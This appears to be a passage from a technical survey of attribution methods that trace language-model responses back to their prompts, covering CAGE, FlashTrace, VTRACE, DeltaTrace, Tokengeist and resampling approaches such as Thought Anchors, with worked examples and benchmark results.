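F = Σ log p(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), with the sum over all response tokens y_t

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass returns the same total as 5,000 separate ones. Integrated Gradients then needs 20 backward passes instead of 100,000. If each pass takes as long as before, the total time falls from 10 hours to about 7 seconds.

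*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used this target to score the prompt tokens for more than 85,000 answers from two Llama models and for 428,000 explanations the models gave of those answers. The scores were used to test whether an explanation depends on the same words as the answer. *ABLE* (2026) applies gradient times input to the same kind of target, the total log-probability of each answer option. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) needs no gradients and scores a prompt token by how much the log-probability of the whole response falls without that token's information.

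The total no longer shows which input mattered for which part of the response. Suppose a model summarizes a medical trial as "The drug works, but it can cause headaches", and the prompt's sentences have these effects on the log-probability of each half:

| Sentence in the prompt | "The drug works" | "but it can cause headaches" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms fell by half. | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Some patients had headaches. | −2 | +6 | +4 |
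| Most patients felt fine. | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| The trial took place in Leeds. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two sentences get the same score although they support different claims. The third gets the same score as the irrelevant fourth because its two effects cancel.

A long response makes this worse. If a model writes 4,999 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token answer, the answer contributes only one of the 5,000 terms in the sum. The total may mostly reflect which parts of the prompt made the wording of the reasoning likely.

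Using log-probabilities instead of raw logits also affects the attribution scores. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text, whereas the sum of their logits has no comparable meaning. But Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that the two can rank parts of the prompt differently even for a single output token. On 120 short factual questions, Integrated Gradients scores for the logit and the log-probability of the same token had a rank correlation of only 0.57. The rankings can differ because raising a token's logit doesn't raise its log-probability if its competitors' logits rise just as much.

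A researcher interested only in the answer can restrict the sum to the answer's tokens. The model's reasoning then counts as input and can receive most of the attribution.

### Credit that stays on the model's own text

Pan and colleagues showed this absorption with Qwen3 8B on a retrieval task from RULER, a benchmark for long contexts. The prompt scatters assignments such as "X1 = 12345" and "X2 = X1" through irrelevant text, and the model has to follow the chain. It answered correctly both with and without writing out its reasoning first. When they used AttnLRP to explain the answer, the reasoning tokens received about 80% of the credit, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer.

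Recovery, the share of the true evidence that ranks in the top 10% of prompt tokens, fell from 26% for the direct answer to below 10% with reasoning. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so the scores with reasoning were no better than guessing.

The credit left on the prompt must also have moved to different tokens, because absorption alone can't explain this fall. The ranking leaves out everything the model wrote, so recovery would have stayed at 26% if all the prompt's scores had shrunk by the same factor. Such a shift is plausible because once the reasoning contains the right values, the model may use the prompt mainly for other things, such as what the question asks for.

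The experiment used a single example, however, and the paper is inconsistent about the method. Its main text describes AttnLRP throughout, but according to an appendix, the recovery figures come from deleting parts of the prompt. The paper's larger tests fit the appendix better. On four versions of the same task, with up to 100 prompts each, AttnLRP recovered 17% to 23% of the evidence after reasoning, while deletion recovered only 1% to 6%. Deletion does badly because, if the reasoning already repeats "X2 = X1", removing that line from the prompt hardly changes the probability of the answer.

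Other measurements support this pattern. In a model that reads both images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) found that 22% of a generated token's credit went to the token just before it, and 58% to the previous 20 tokens. The pattern also appears without long reasoning. Nguyen's questions had answers of at most 16 tokens, but the part of the answer already written received 29% of the credit, compared with 25% for the question. Another 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, many of which carry no content.

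### Is absorption an error?

If a problem says that Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more, a model might write "3 + 4 = 7, so the answer is 7". To explain the final "7", we could change the "4" in the prompt to "5" and leave the reasoning as it is. The model would probably still finish with "7", because it can copy the result from its own text. A score near zero for the prompt's "4" is therefore correct as a measure of direct influence. But if the model could also rewrite its reasoning, it would probably write "3 + 5 = 8" and answer "8", because the number in the prompt strongly affects the answer through the reasoning.

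So absorption is a problem only when someone concludes from it that the prompt didn't matter, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. In one of his examples, a model's summary contains a false statement, and a developer finds that most of the credit for the statement goes to the words just before it. The developer might rule out the source document as a cause and try to fix how the model generates text. But a misleading sentence in the document could have started the summary in the wrong direction, and the developer couldn't tell that from these scores.

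Some of the absorbed credit could still be wrong, because the attribution method may be inaccurate. Nguyen tested this by perturbing the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt and the answer so far. The scores beat random rankings for 91% of target tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. They therefore contain information about direct influence, although beating a random ranking is a weak test.

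Leaving the generated text out of the scores doesn't solve the problem. Pan and colleagues do this for the methods they compare with FlashTrace. They discard the scores of generated tokens and rescale the rest, which keeps the prompt tokens in the same order. Nguyen instead keeps the generated tokens at their real values while Integrated Gradients moves the prompt from the reference to the actual input. This changes the path and the order of the prompt tokens, and only about half of the top five stay the same.

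Nguyen's version can help when we are interested in the direct link. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. Holding those words fixed concentrates the credit on "black". But in Tom's problem, both versions would still give the prompt's "4" almost no credit, because they measure what the prompt adds once the reasoning is already there.

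### Where gradients stop

It might seem that a gradient could simply continue from the answer through the reasoning to the prompt. It can't, because at each step the model's probabilities lead to the choice of one particular token. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) uses a standard way of writing this choice that separates the randomness from the model:

chosen token = the token v with the largest z(v) + g(v)

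Here z(v) is the token's logit and g(v) is Gumbel noise, which is random noise from a fixed distribution. Suppose "red" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, and "blue" has a logit of 1.5 and noise of 0.4. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes "red". If a small change to the prompt raises the logit of "blue" by 0.01, the model still writes "red" and the next step receives the same token. If the logit of "blue" rises by more than 0.4, the model writes "blue", and everything after it may change.

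The gradient through the choice is therefore zero almost everywhere, which is an extreme form of saturation. The same problem occurs without randomness, because always picking the most likely token is just as abrupt.

Some gradient still reaches the prompt, because later positions attend to it directly and to the activations at earlier generated positions, which contain information from the prompt. The only route it lacks is through the identity of each generated token. That route is often important in reasoning, as with the "7" that the model copies from its own sum.

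Researchers who train networks with discrete choices often use the Gumbel-softmax approximation. It divides the totals by a temperature and applies a softmax, which gives a blend of tokens instead of a single one. In the example, a temperature of 1 gives 60% "red" and 40% "blue", and a temperature of 0.1 gives 98% and 2%. *Guided Discrete Diffusion for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) describes a version that passes the real token forward and uses the blend only for the gradient. *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) lists both approaches among the usual ways to get gradients past a discrete choice during training.

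Approximations that blend tokens are less suitable for explaining a finished response, because a blend of "red" and "blue" is not a token the model could have written. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single token, but it also pushes most gradients back toward zero. Errors could also build up, since a 5,000-token response would need thousands of these approximations in a row.

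The choice of a token has no useful gradient, but its log-probability does, so researchers usually hold the response fixed and measure how its log-probability depends on the prompt. This is called fixed-response attribution. It identifies which parts of the prompt supported the text the model wrote. Finding out what the model would have written after a different prompt requires generating new responses.

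Discrete choices inside a model can cause similar trouble. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can switch experts as Integrated Gradients moves from the reference to the real input, which can make the output jump. The gradient doesn't include this jump, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the target. Nguyen measured the gap between the two on questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B. When the router was free to switch, the typical gap was 56% of the change in the target with 20 points along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so using more points didn't reliably help. With 200 points, keeping the experts chosen for the real input reduced the gap to 17%.

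### Models that don't write from left to right

Masked diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks and fill them in over a series of denoising steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) adapts Integrated Gradients to this process. At each step, the target is based on the log-probabilities of the tokens filled in so far. The reference run keeps the same generated tokens but masks the prompt, and the path connects its activations at a chosen layer to those of the original run.

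They tested the method on DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters, using 64 denoising steps and 12 points per path. Covering 12 layers at every step would take 64 × 12 × 12 = 9,216 gradient calculations. This total grows with the number of denoising steps, not directly with the length of the response.

Scores computed at each step show when each part of the prompt matters. In one task, the model filled in the missing third sentence of a five-sentence story. At the first steps, the amount of credit on the surrounding sentences was unrelated to the quality of the result. A relation appeared later and grew stronger as the model settled on its wording, a change that averaging over all the steps would have hidden.

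The gradient also breaks in diffusion models, because filling in a blank is a discrete choice. Aswal and Hudelot hold the generated tokens constant at each step, so no gradient passes through the model's earlier choices. Their scores measure how the prompt supports the text at that step, given what the model has already filled in. They recommend treating the results as hypotheses to test by intervention, and have tried the method only on this one small model.

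## How can credit be traced through generated text back to the prompt?

When a model copies a "7" from its own reasoning, most of the credit for its answer goes to that earlier "7". To trace the credit back to the prompt, we can find where the earlier "7" came from and repeat this step until we reach the prompt. In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz introduced a method based on this idea, called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations).

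CAGE runs an ordinary attribution method on every generated token and keeps the scores for all earlier tokens, including the ones the model wrote. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so the weights leading into each generated token add up to 1. These weights form a token influence graph, in which every link runs from an earlier token to a later one.

### A graph with four tokens

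Suppose the prompt has two tokens, p1 and p2, and the model writes two more, g1 and then g2:

| Generated token | Weight from p1 | Weight from p2 | Weight from g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| g2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Going by direct scores alone, p1 and p2 matter equally to g2, with 0.1 each. But g2 depends mostly on g1, and g1 depends mostly on p1. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths gives

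p1: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

p2: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26

For a longer response, CAGE puts all the weights into a matrix A, with one row for each token. A² then contains the totals for paths with two links, A³ for paths with three, and so on. The sum over all paths is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The series ends after finitely many terms because no token influences itself or an earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues use the same sum to prune feature graphs. The prompt tokens' scores in each generated token's row of Y add up to 1 because every generated token passes on all the credit it receives. CAGE explains a whole sentence of the answer by adding up the rows for that sentence's tokens.

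### How much the graph helps

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five methods for the direct scores and four Llama and Qwen models, working with sentences instead of tokens to save time. These are the attribution coverage scores, where higher is better, for the two larger models on the maths problems with distractor sentences:

| Source of the direct scores | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, traced | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, traced |
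|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Integrated Gradients times attention | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| Deleting sentences, change in all next-token probabilities | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| Replacing text with another model's predictions | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
| Deleting sentences, fall in the response's log-probability | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

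Across all four models, tracing improved coverage in 17 of 20 cases, by 40% on average. The gains were largest for the last two methods, which fits the earlier finding that deletion does badly once the reasoning repeats the prompt. Tracing did not improve Integrated Gradients' coverage on Llama 3 8B, which was already very low. Tracing can only combine the links it is given, so it can't correct bad ones.

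CAGE's results are better on the deletion tests. Tracing improved both RISE and MAS in all 120 comparisons, including those with Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B. The average gain ranged from 11% to 16% across datasets, but some individual gains were tiny, such as a drop in RISE from 0.185 to 0.184.

### What the weights leave out

Setting negative scores to zero means the explanation can't show which text made an output less likely. In the medical trial example, the sentence about headaches lowered the probability of "The drug works", but would have no link to it. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because multiplying negative weights can flip the sign at every link, and large positive and negative paths can cancel each other or grow uncontrollably.

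The CAGE paper's tests suggest that rescaling the weights to add up to 1 matters more than excluding negative weights. On 100 questions from MoreHopQA, a dataset that requires several steps of reasoning, CAGE had a RISE score of 0.186 with Qwen 3 8B and sentence deletion. It scored 0.212 without the rescaling and 0.214 when negative weights were also allowed. With Integrated Gradients times attention, all three versions scored between 0.346 and 0.354, so neither choice made much difference.

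Rescaling also removes the absolute size of the effects, so effects of 0.02 and 0.01 become the same weights as effects of 2 and 1. The prompt receives a total credit of 1 even if the answer came mostly from what the model learned in training.

Multiplying along a path also assumes that later text uses the same information from a sentence that the sentence took from the prompt. Suppose the model writes "Tom bought 4 apples on Monday", using one prompt sentence for the number and another for the day, and then uses only the number in its answer. The graph still gives the prompt sentence about the day a share of the credit. Tracing credit through single tokens instead of sentences makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the activations at one position can hold several kinds of information.

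### Scoring a whole span in one pass

CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated token or sentence. FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids this by scoring many target tokens together. It starts from the same decomposition as Information Flow Routes, in which source token j adds its transformed value v_j, times the attention weight α(i,j), to target token i. For a whole span of target tokens, the source's contribution is

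Σ α(i,j) · v_j = v_j · Σ α(i,j), with both sums over the target tokens i

The vector v_j can be factored out of the sum because it is the same for every target token. If three target tokens put weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on a source with the value (2, −1), the source's contribution to the span is 0.6 × (2, −1) = (1.2, −0.6). FlashTrace also sums the target tokens' own vectors, then computes one proximity score for each source instead of one for every pair of source and target.

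For M target tokens, N tokens of context and vectors of length D, this reduces the work in each layer from about M × N × D to N × (M + D). The program still adds up M attention weights for each source, but each weight is a single number. With 5,000 target tokens and D = 4,096, the estimated work falls by a factor of about 2,250. In practice, FlashTrace was over 130 times faster than Information Flow Routes on a target of that length.

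The shortcut lets contributions cancel before the method scores them. If a source adds (1, 0) at one target token and (−1, 0) at another, its total is zero and so is its score. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that cancellation is possible but report no sign that it hurt their results. FlashTrace also sums each position's scores across all layers, so a token gets credit whenever an attention head reads from its position, even in late layers where that position holds information from other tokens.

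### The recursive hop

FlashTrace then traces the credit assigned to the model's reasoning back to the prompt. In the four-token example, the first pass explains g2 and gives 0.1 to each prompt token and 0.8 to g1. The second pass explains the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the credit it received. Here the only reasoning token is g1, and the pass gives 0.8 to p1 and 0.2 to p2. FlashTrace multiplies these scores by 0.8, the share of credit the reasoning received in the first pass, and adds them to the first scores. The totals are again 0.74 for p1 and 0.26 for p2.

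The two methods differ once there is more reasoning. The second pass explains a weighted mixture of all the reasoning tokens at once, and much of its credit goes to other reasoning tokens. If 80% of the credit goes to the reasoning on every pass, the prompt has 20% after the first pass, 36% after one hop and 59% after three. FlashTrace normally stops after one hop and drops the credit still on the reasoning tokens.

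Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and the exhaustive version took 11.2 seconds. FlashTrace was slightly less faithful, with a RISE score of 0.128 against 0.116 and a MAS score of 0.205 against 0.193 (lower is better for both).

The hop made almost no difference on that dataset. Without it, RISE was 0.127 and MAS was 0.209. With three hops, RISE was 0.133 and MAS was unchanged. These figures don't support Pan and colleagues' description of the first hop as a significant improvement. FlashTrace still beats Information Flow Routes, which scored 0.146 on RISE, so its lead must come mostly from how it scores a span.

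FlashTrace's speed advantage also depends on a long target. On multi-step questions with 4,096 tokens of context, it took 9.1 seconds. Information Flow Routes took 12.7 seconds and AttnLRP took 2.6, but both explained only the short answers.

FlashTrace's scores, like other proximity scores, measure information flow rather than causal effect, so Pan and colleagues use deletion tests to check whether the two agree. They found that the scores can fail when evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, because none of those tokens may rank near the top. They also found that formatting or linking words can receive more credit than their meaning justifies.

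### All paths at once, with images

VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, avoids choosing a number of hops. It scores every pair of tokens using the activations from a single forward pass, then sums over all paths with nearly the same formula as CAGE:

R = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Here Ŵ contains the pair scores divided by the largest score. The factor γ is normally 1 but can give less weight to longer paths. Explaining every generated token took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for one span.

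The paper applies this to models that answer questions about images. In one example, the image patch showing an officer's cap is important evidence but ranks 164th of 176 by direct score. Following only the strongest path moves it to 51st, and adding up all paths moves it to 2nd, because many weak paths run through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

Unlike CAGE, VTRACE doesn't make the weights into each token add up to 1, so the total weight between two tokens, summed over all paths, can grow with the length of the text. If every token had a weight of 0.01 on every later one, two tokens with 1,000 others between them would have a direct weight of 0.01 but a total of about 210. Long paths could then dominate the ranking, although the deletion tests show no evidence that this makes the ranking worse.

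Images add a further problem because text tokens tend to get higher scores than image patches. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, neither Information Flow Routes nor FlashTrace ranked any patch among its top ten tokens. VTRACE corrects the balance by measuring how much the response's log-probability falls when it masks the image, the text, and then both. If the drops are 4, 10 and 12, the Shapley value is (4 + 12 − 10) / 2 = 3 for the image and (10 + 12 − 4) / 2 = 9 for the text. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores to make up 25% of the total, without changing the order of the patches among themselves.

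On six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE beat seven other methods, including FlashTrace and AttnLRP. In tests that ranked images and text together, it improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and the deletion score by 18.0%. Most of the improvement depends on the paths. Removing them lowered the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the rebalancing lowered it only to 0.602.

This seems to contradict the FlashTrace result, where hops hardly mattered. But VTRACE's direct scores are fairly weak, at 0.470 compared with an average of about 0.54 for Information Flow Routes on these benchmarks, so the paths have more to improve.

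### Secant slopes in place of gradients

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) traces credit to the prompt without hops. It attributes the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, by comparing two runs with the same response. One run uses the real prompt, and the other replaces the source tokens with end-of-sequence tokens. All the credit goes to the prompt because the generated tokens are identical in both runs and so can't receive any.

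DeltaTrace then divides the difference between the two runs in a single backward pass. Instead of the gradient, it uses the secant slope, the slope of the straight line between the two values:

secant slope = (h − h′) / (a − a′)

Here a and h are an operation's input and output in the original run, and a′ and h′ are their values in the reference run. In the earlier sigmoid example, the gradient predicted a change of only 0.020. The secant slope is 0.878 / 8 = 0.110, and multiplying the unrounded slope by the input change of 8 gives exactly the true change of 0.878.

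Operations with two changing inputs need a rule for sharing. Suppose an attention weight is 0.2 in the reference run and 0.8 in the original, while the value it multiplies goes from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 2.4. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the other factor's average:

- The change in the value gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.
- The change in the weight gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Together these make up the whole 2.2. The part that belongs to the weight continues back through the softmax to the query and key. On the Mary prompt, the second "John" could therefore get credit for redirecting a name mover, which it can't get from FlashTrace. The softmax rule looks like the ordinary derivative but uses a special average of each weight over the two runs:

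slope for match score i = ℓ_i · (m_i − m̄), where ℓ_i = (p_i − p′_i) / (log p_i − log p′_i)

Here p_i and p′_i are the attention weights in the two runs, m_i is the slope arriving at weight i, and m̄ is the average of these slopes weighted by ℓ. When the two weights are equal, ℓ_i is that weight.

DeltaTrace's final score for a token is the change in the token's embedding times the slope propagated back to it. The scores can be negative, and they add up exactly to the measured difference in log-probability. Integrated Gradients scores only approach this total as the number of points grows, while DeltaTrace needs two forward runs and one backward pass. DeltaTrace's word scores also add up to sentence scores, which isn't true of proximity scores.

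DeltaTrace's scores, like those from relevance propagation, can depend on how a network computes a function. Suppose a network multiplies three numbers that all change from 0 to 1. If it computes (a × b) × c, DeltaTrace's rule gives c half the credit and a and b a quarter each. If it computes a × (b × c), a gets half, and b and c get a quarter each.

### Where FlashTrace still wins

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released, which cover 13 tasks. With Qwen3 8B, it had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. These are some of the results, where a needle is a sentence containing a number the model must find:

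| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | Needles recovered, FlashTrace | Needles recovered, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the numbers for 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Find the numbers for 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Find the numbers for 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| Find 8 numbers for one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 20% | 25% |
| Competition maths | 0.349 | 0.232 | | |
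| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | | |

FlashTrace has a better RISE score than DeltaTrace on all three tasks with several keys, even though DeltaTrace recovers more of the needles. This may be because the response repeats the keys, which also appear in the question, so removing the question could lower the response's probability more than removing a needle.

On Qwen3.5 9B, which combines ordinary attention with layers that keep a running memory, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by RISE and 12 by MAS. Its RISE losses were on the same three tasks and, narrowly, on the longest chain of variables. The two methods took about the same time on 16 examples with Qwen3 8B, 11.4 seconds against 12.2.

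The deletion tests suit DeltaTrace especially well because they measure how the log-probability of the whole response changes as end-of-sequence tokens replace the prompt, and DeltaTrace divides up exactly that change. It has no such built-in advantage in the recovery tests.

### Why the recovery tables disagree

On the variable-tracking tasks, where the model follows assignments such as "X2 = X1", older methods do far better in Liang and colleagues' tables than in Pan and colleagues'. Each pair of figures below gives the share of the evidence recovered, first according to Pan and colleagues and then according to Liang and colleagues:

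| Length of the chain | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (three parallel chains) | 14%, 81% | 21%, 83% | 70%, 72% | 94% |
| 4 | 25%, 70% | 23%, 71% | 76%, 68% | 71% |
| 6 | 20%, 84% | 20%, 85% | 66%, 82% | 95% |
| 10 | 16%, 83% | 17%, 77% | 51%, 83% | 91% |

The appendices explain most of the gap. Pan and colleagues rank all the prompt's tokens and count how much of the evidence is in the top 10%. Liang and colleagues rank only the passage's tokens, so the question and instructions can't take up places among the top tokens. They also count the top 20% for chains of length 6 and the top 30% for length 10. Both papers use 10% in the first two rows, so most of the difference there must come from leaving out the question and instructions.

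In the original comparison, Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP seem to have ranked the passage quite well, even after the model had written out its reasoning, but they ranked the question's tokens higher still. High scores for the question aren't necessarily a mistake, since the response depends on the question. Pan and colleagues' own deletion tests fit this explanation. For the chain of length 4, FlashTrace recovered three times as much evidence as Information Flow Routes, yet its RISE score was slightly worse, 0.110 against 0.102.

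Within the passage, FlashTrace averages 77% over the four tasks, even though Liang and colleagues ran it with three hops. Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP both average 79% without tracing any reasoning, and DeltaTrace averages 88%. Tracing through the reasoning therefore seems much less important for ranking within the passage than it did in the first table.

The needle tasks don't show the same jump, because both papers use the same selection of tokens and a 10% allowance. The prompts have about 1,024 tokens, so the top 10% holds 102. If each needle takes about 20 tokens, four should fit, but eight take 160, so even a perfect ranking would recover only 64%. The actual scores with eight keys are 8% and 14%, which are too low for this limit to explain. A random ranking would recover about 10%.

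### Conversations with tools

An AI agent's conversation has a similar structure on a larger scale. The agent looks things up, summarizes what it found and later relies on its own summary. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". This claim rests on a health reason the customer gave five messages earlier and on an insurance record, which the agent found using the customer's ID from near the start of the conversation. Ordinary attribution instead points to the message just before the claim, which only confirms that the booking was cancelled.

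Tokengeist, released in July 2026, works backwards through whole messages:

1. Attribute the claim to the earlier messages and keep the three with the highest scores.
2. Stop at any message from the user or the system, because it came from outside.
3. From a tool's result, go to the message in which the agent called the tool.
4. Attribute any message the agent wrote in the same way, for up to eight links back.
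5. Drop links that score less than 85% of the strongest link from the same message.

The researchers tested this on 3,970 claims in 685 conversations. Source recall is the share of the original sources that a method finds, and link F1 also penalizes wrong or missing links between messages. On TauBench, a set of airline and retail conversations, the averages over four models were:

| Scoring method | Source recall, one pass | Source recall, one pass plus step 3 | Source recall, Tokengeist | Link F1, one pass | Link F1, Tokengeist |
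|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 15% | 16% | 87% | 19 | 53 |
| Attention with learned weights | 20% | 21% | 86% | 18 | 55 |
| Attention on random subsets of the text | 28% | 32% | 65% | 12 | 21 |
| Text similarity | 40% | | 77% | 10 | 15 |

For the first two methods together, recursion raises source recall from 18% to 87%. The fixed rule for tool results contributes almost nothing to this, though it accounts for about a third of their gain in link F1. In the other set of conversations, among sources five to nine messages back, average attention found 40% of those one link away but only 8% of those at least four links away, so distance alone doesn't explain the missed sources. Tokengeist found 93% and 87% respectively.

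Text similarity, in the last row of the table, compares the wording of sentences without using the model's internals, yet with recursion it finds 77% of the sources. This makes source recall less convincing as evidence about the model. Text similarity does much worse than attention on the links, so the model's internals seem to help mainly with tracing the path between the source and the claim.

Language models also produced the correct answers in this test. One model chose the claims, four drew the graphs, and people settled the 1.1% of cases where no two graphs agreed well enough. Tang and colleagues say their scores measure agreement with this standard, not with the model's internal causes. In the main TauBench test, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages, while the attention came from smaller open models that read the transcript afterwards. Recursion helped about as much when the smaller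 models explained messages they had written themselves, raising source recall from 31% to 89% for Llama 3.1 8B. That test covered only claims whose whole chain of sources survived when the model rewrote the conversation.

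## Does explaining one response explain why the model gave it?

Methods such as CAGE and DeltaTrace attribute a response to parts of the prompt, but only for a response the model has already written. As in the example of Tom's apples, a word that hardly affects the answer in that response may still determine the answer when the model writes a new response.

Suppose the prompt is "Tickets cost $12 and members pay half. Mia is a member. What do 3 tickets cost in total?" The model writes "Mia pays $6 per ticket. 3 × 6 = 18. The answer is 18." If we change "Mia is a member" to "Mia is a visitor" but keep the original response, the final "18" stays very likely. If the model writes a new response to the changed prompt, it will probably start with $12 per ticket and answer 36.

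The chance of an answer depends on all the reasoning the model might write:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning), with the sum over all possible reasoning texts

An attribution for the answer token alone measures changes in only the last factor, and only for the reasoning the model wrote in that response. Suppose the model reasons with the half price 95% of the time for a member and 3% for a visitor. After half-price reasoning, it answers 18 with a probability of 0.99 for a member and 0.97 for a visitor. After full-price reasoning, the probability is 0.01 for either. Changing "member" to "visitor" then lowers the share of new responses that answer 18 from 94% to 4%, but it lowers the probability of the final "18" after the fixed half-price reasoning by only 0.02.

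Liang and colleagues explain the log-probability of the whole response, which does give "member" credit for the "$6". But that target also gives credit to words that affect only the wording:

| Change to the prompt | Probability of the final "18", response fixed | Log-probability of the whole response, fixed | New responses that answer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | −2.0 | 94% |
| "a member" becomes "a visitor" | 0.97 | −5.5 | 4% |
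| "Mia" becomes "Leo" | 0.99 | −12.0 | 94% |

Changing the name makes a response about Mia very unlikely, but the new response about Leo has the same answer.

### Cutting the text and writing on

To measure how a reasoning step affects the final answer, researchers use resampling:

1. Cut the response just before the step, so that the model has to write something in its place.
2. Generate many continuations and record their answers.
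3. Cut the response just after the step, so that the step stays in, and generate continuations again.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. They generated 100 continuations from every sentence. The model often replaces a sentence with one that means the same, which reveals little, so their main measure uses only continuations whose first sentence has a different meaning.

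Sentences that make a plan or express doubt changed the answers most, and sentences that calculate or recall facts changed them less. When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations mattered most. Once the model has written a plan, nearly every continuation will include the calculation, so removing one line of arithmetic has little effect, but a model that must answer immediately can't redo that line.

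One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. It then suggests converting the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer of 19. That suggestion had the largest effect of any sentence in the response, but the immediate-answer test misses this effect because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

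Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures that use the model's internals. The first uses attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, called receiver heads. The attention a sentence got from these heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling. For the second measure, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling effects, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

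The correlations were positive for 18 and 19 of the 20 responses, so there is a real connection, but it is too weak for attention to replace resampling. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects in a fixed text, while resampling also includes effects that occur through newly generated text.

### Few steps change the odds

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticize the KL divergence that *Thought Anchors* uses to compare answers. This measure rises even when probability only moves between two irrelevant answers, and it doesn't show whether a step made the final answer more or less likely. They instead measure how much each step changes the probability that the model ends with the answer it actually gave.

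In test responses by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps clearly changed that probability by more than 0.1. Steps that express doubt were again among the most likely to matter in correct responses. Calculations were also among the most likely to matter in correct responses when thinking mode was on.

The wording of a step is a poor guide to whether it matters. In one response, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect, while a similar doubt about the coordinates of one point raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues trained language models to identify the important steps from the text. On correct responses, the trained models reached only 10% to 20% of the maximum score possible given the noise in the measurements.

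Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no effect under resampling, if the model would reach the answer from any point. This also weakens one of their conclusions. With thinking mode on, 61% of responses had a good chance of success from the first step onward, up from 24% without it. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it started writing. But each continuation includes new reasoning, so a model that needs its reasoning and nearly always reasons correctly would give the same result.

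### What resampling costs

To estimate a shift in the frequency of an answer to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, each side of the comparison needs

n = 1.96² × 2p(1 − p) / 0.05²

continuations, where p is the frequency of the answer. Near even odds, n is about 770. Near 95%, it is about 150. With 100 continuations on each side, as in *Thought Anchors*, the margin of error near even odds is about 0.14, and with the 50 that Du and colleagues used it is about 0.20.

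The responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Neighbouring sentences can share continuations, because the cut after one sentence is also the cut before the next. A response of average length therefore has 145 cuts, and 770 continuations at each cut makes about 112,000. If the average continuation has 2,100 tokens, half the length of the response, the model must write about 235 million tokens to explain one response. About half of the replacement sentences count as too similar in meaning to the original, so leaving them out roughly doubles the total.

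Testing so many steps also produces false alarms. With 300 steps and a 5% error rate, about 15 would seem important even if none were. Du and colleagues reduce both problems by looking for points where the probability shifts and then stays at its new level, which combines the evidence from neighbouring steps.

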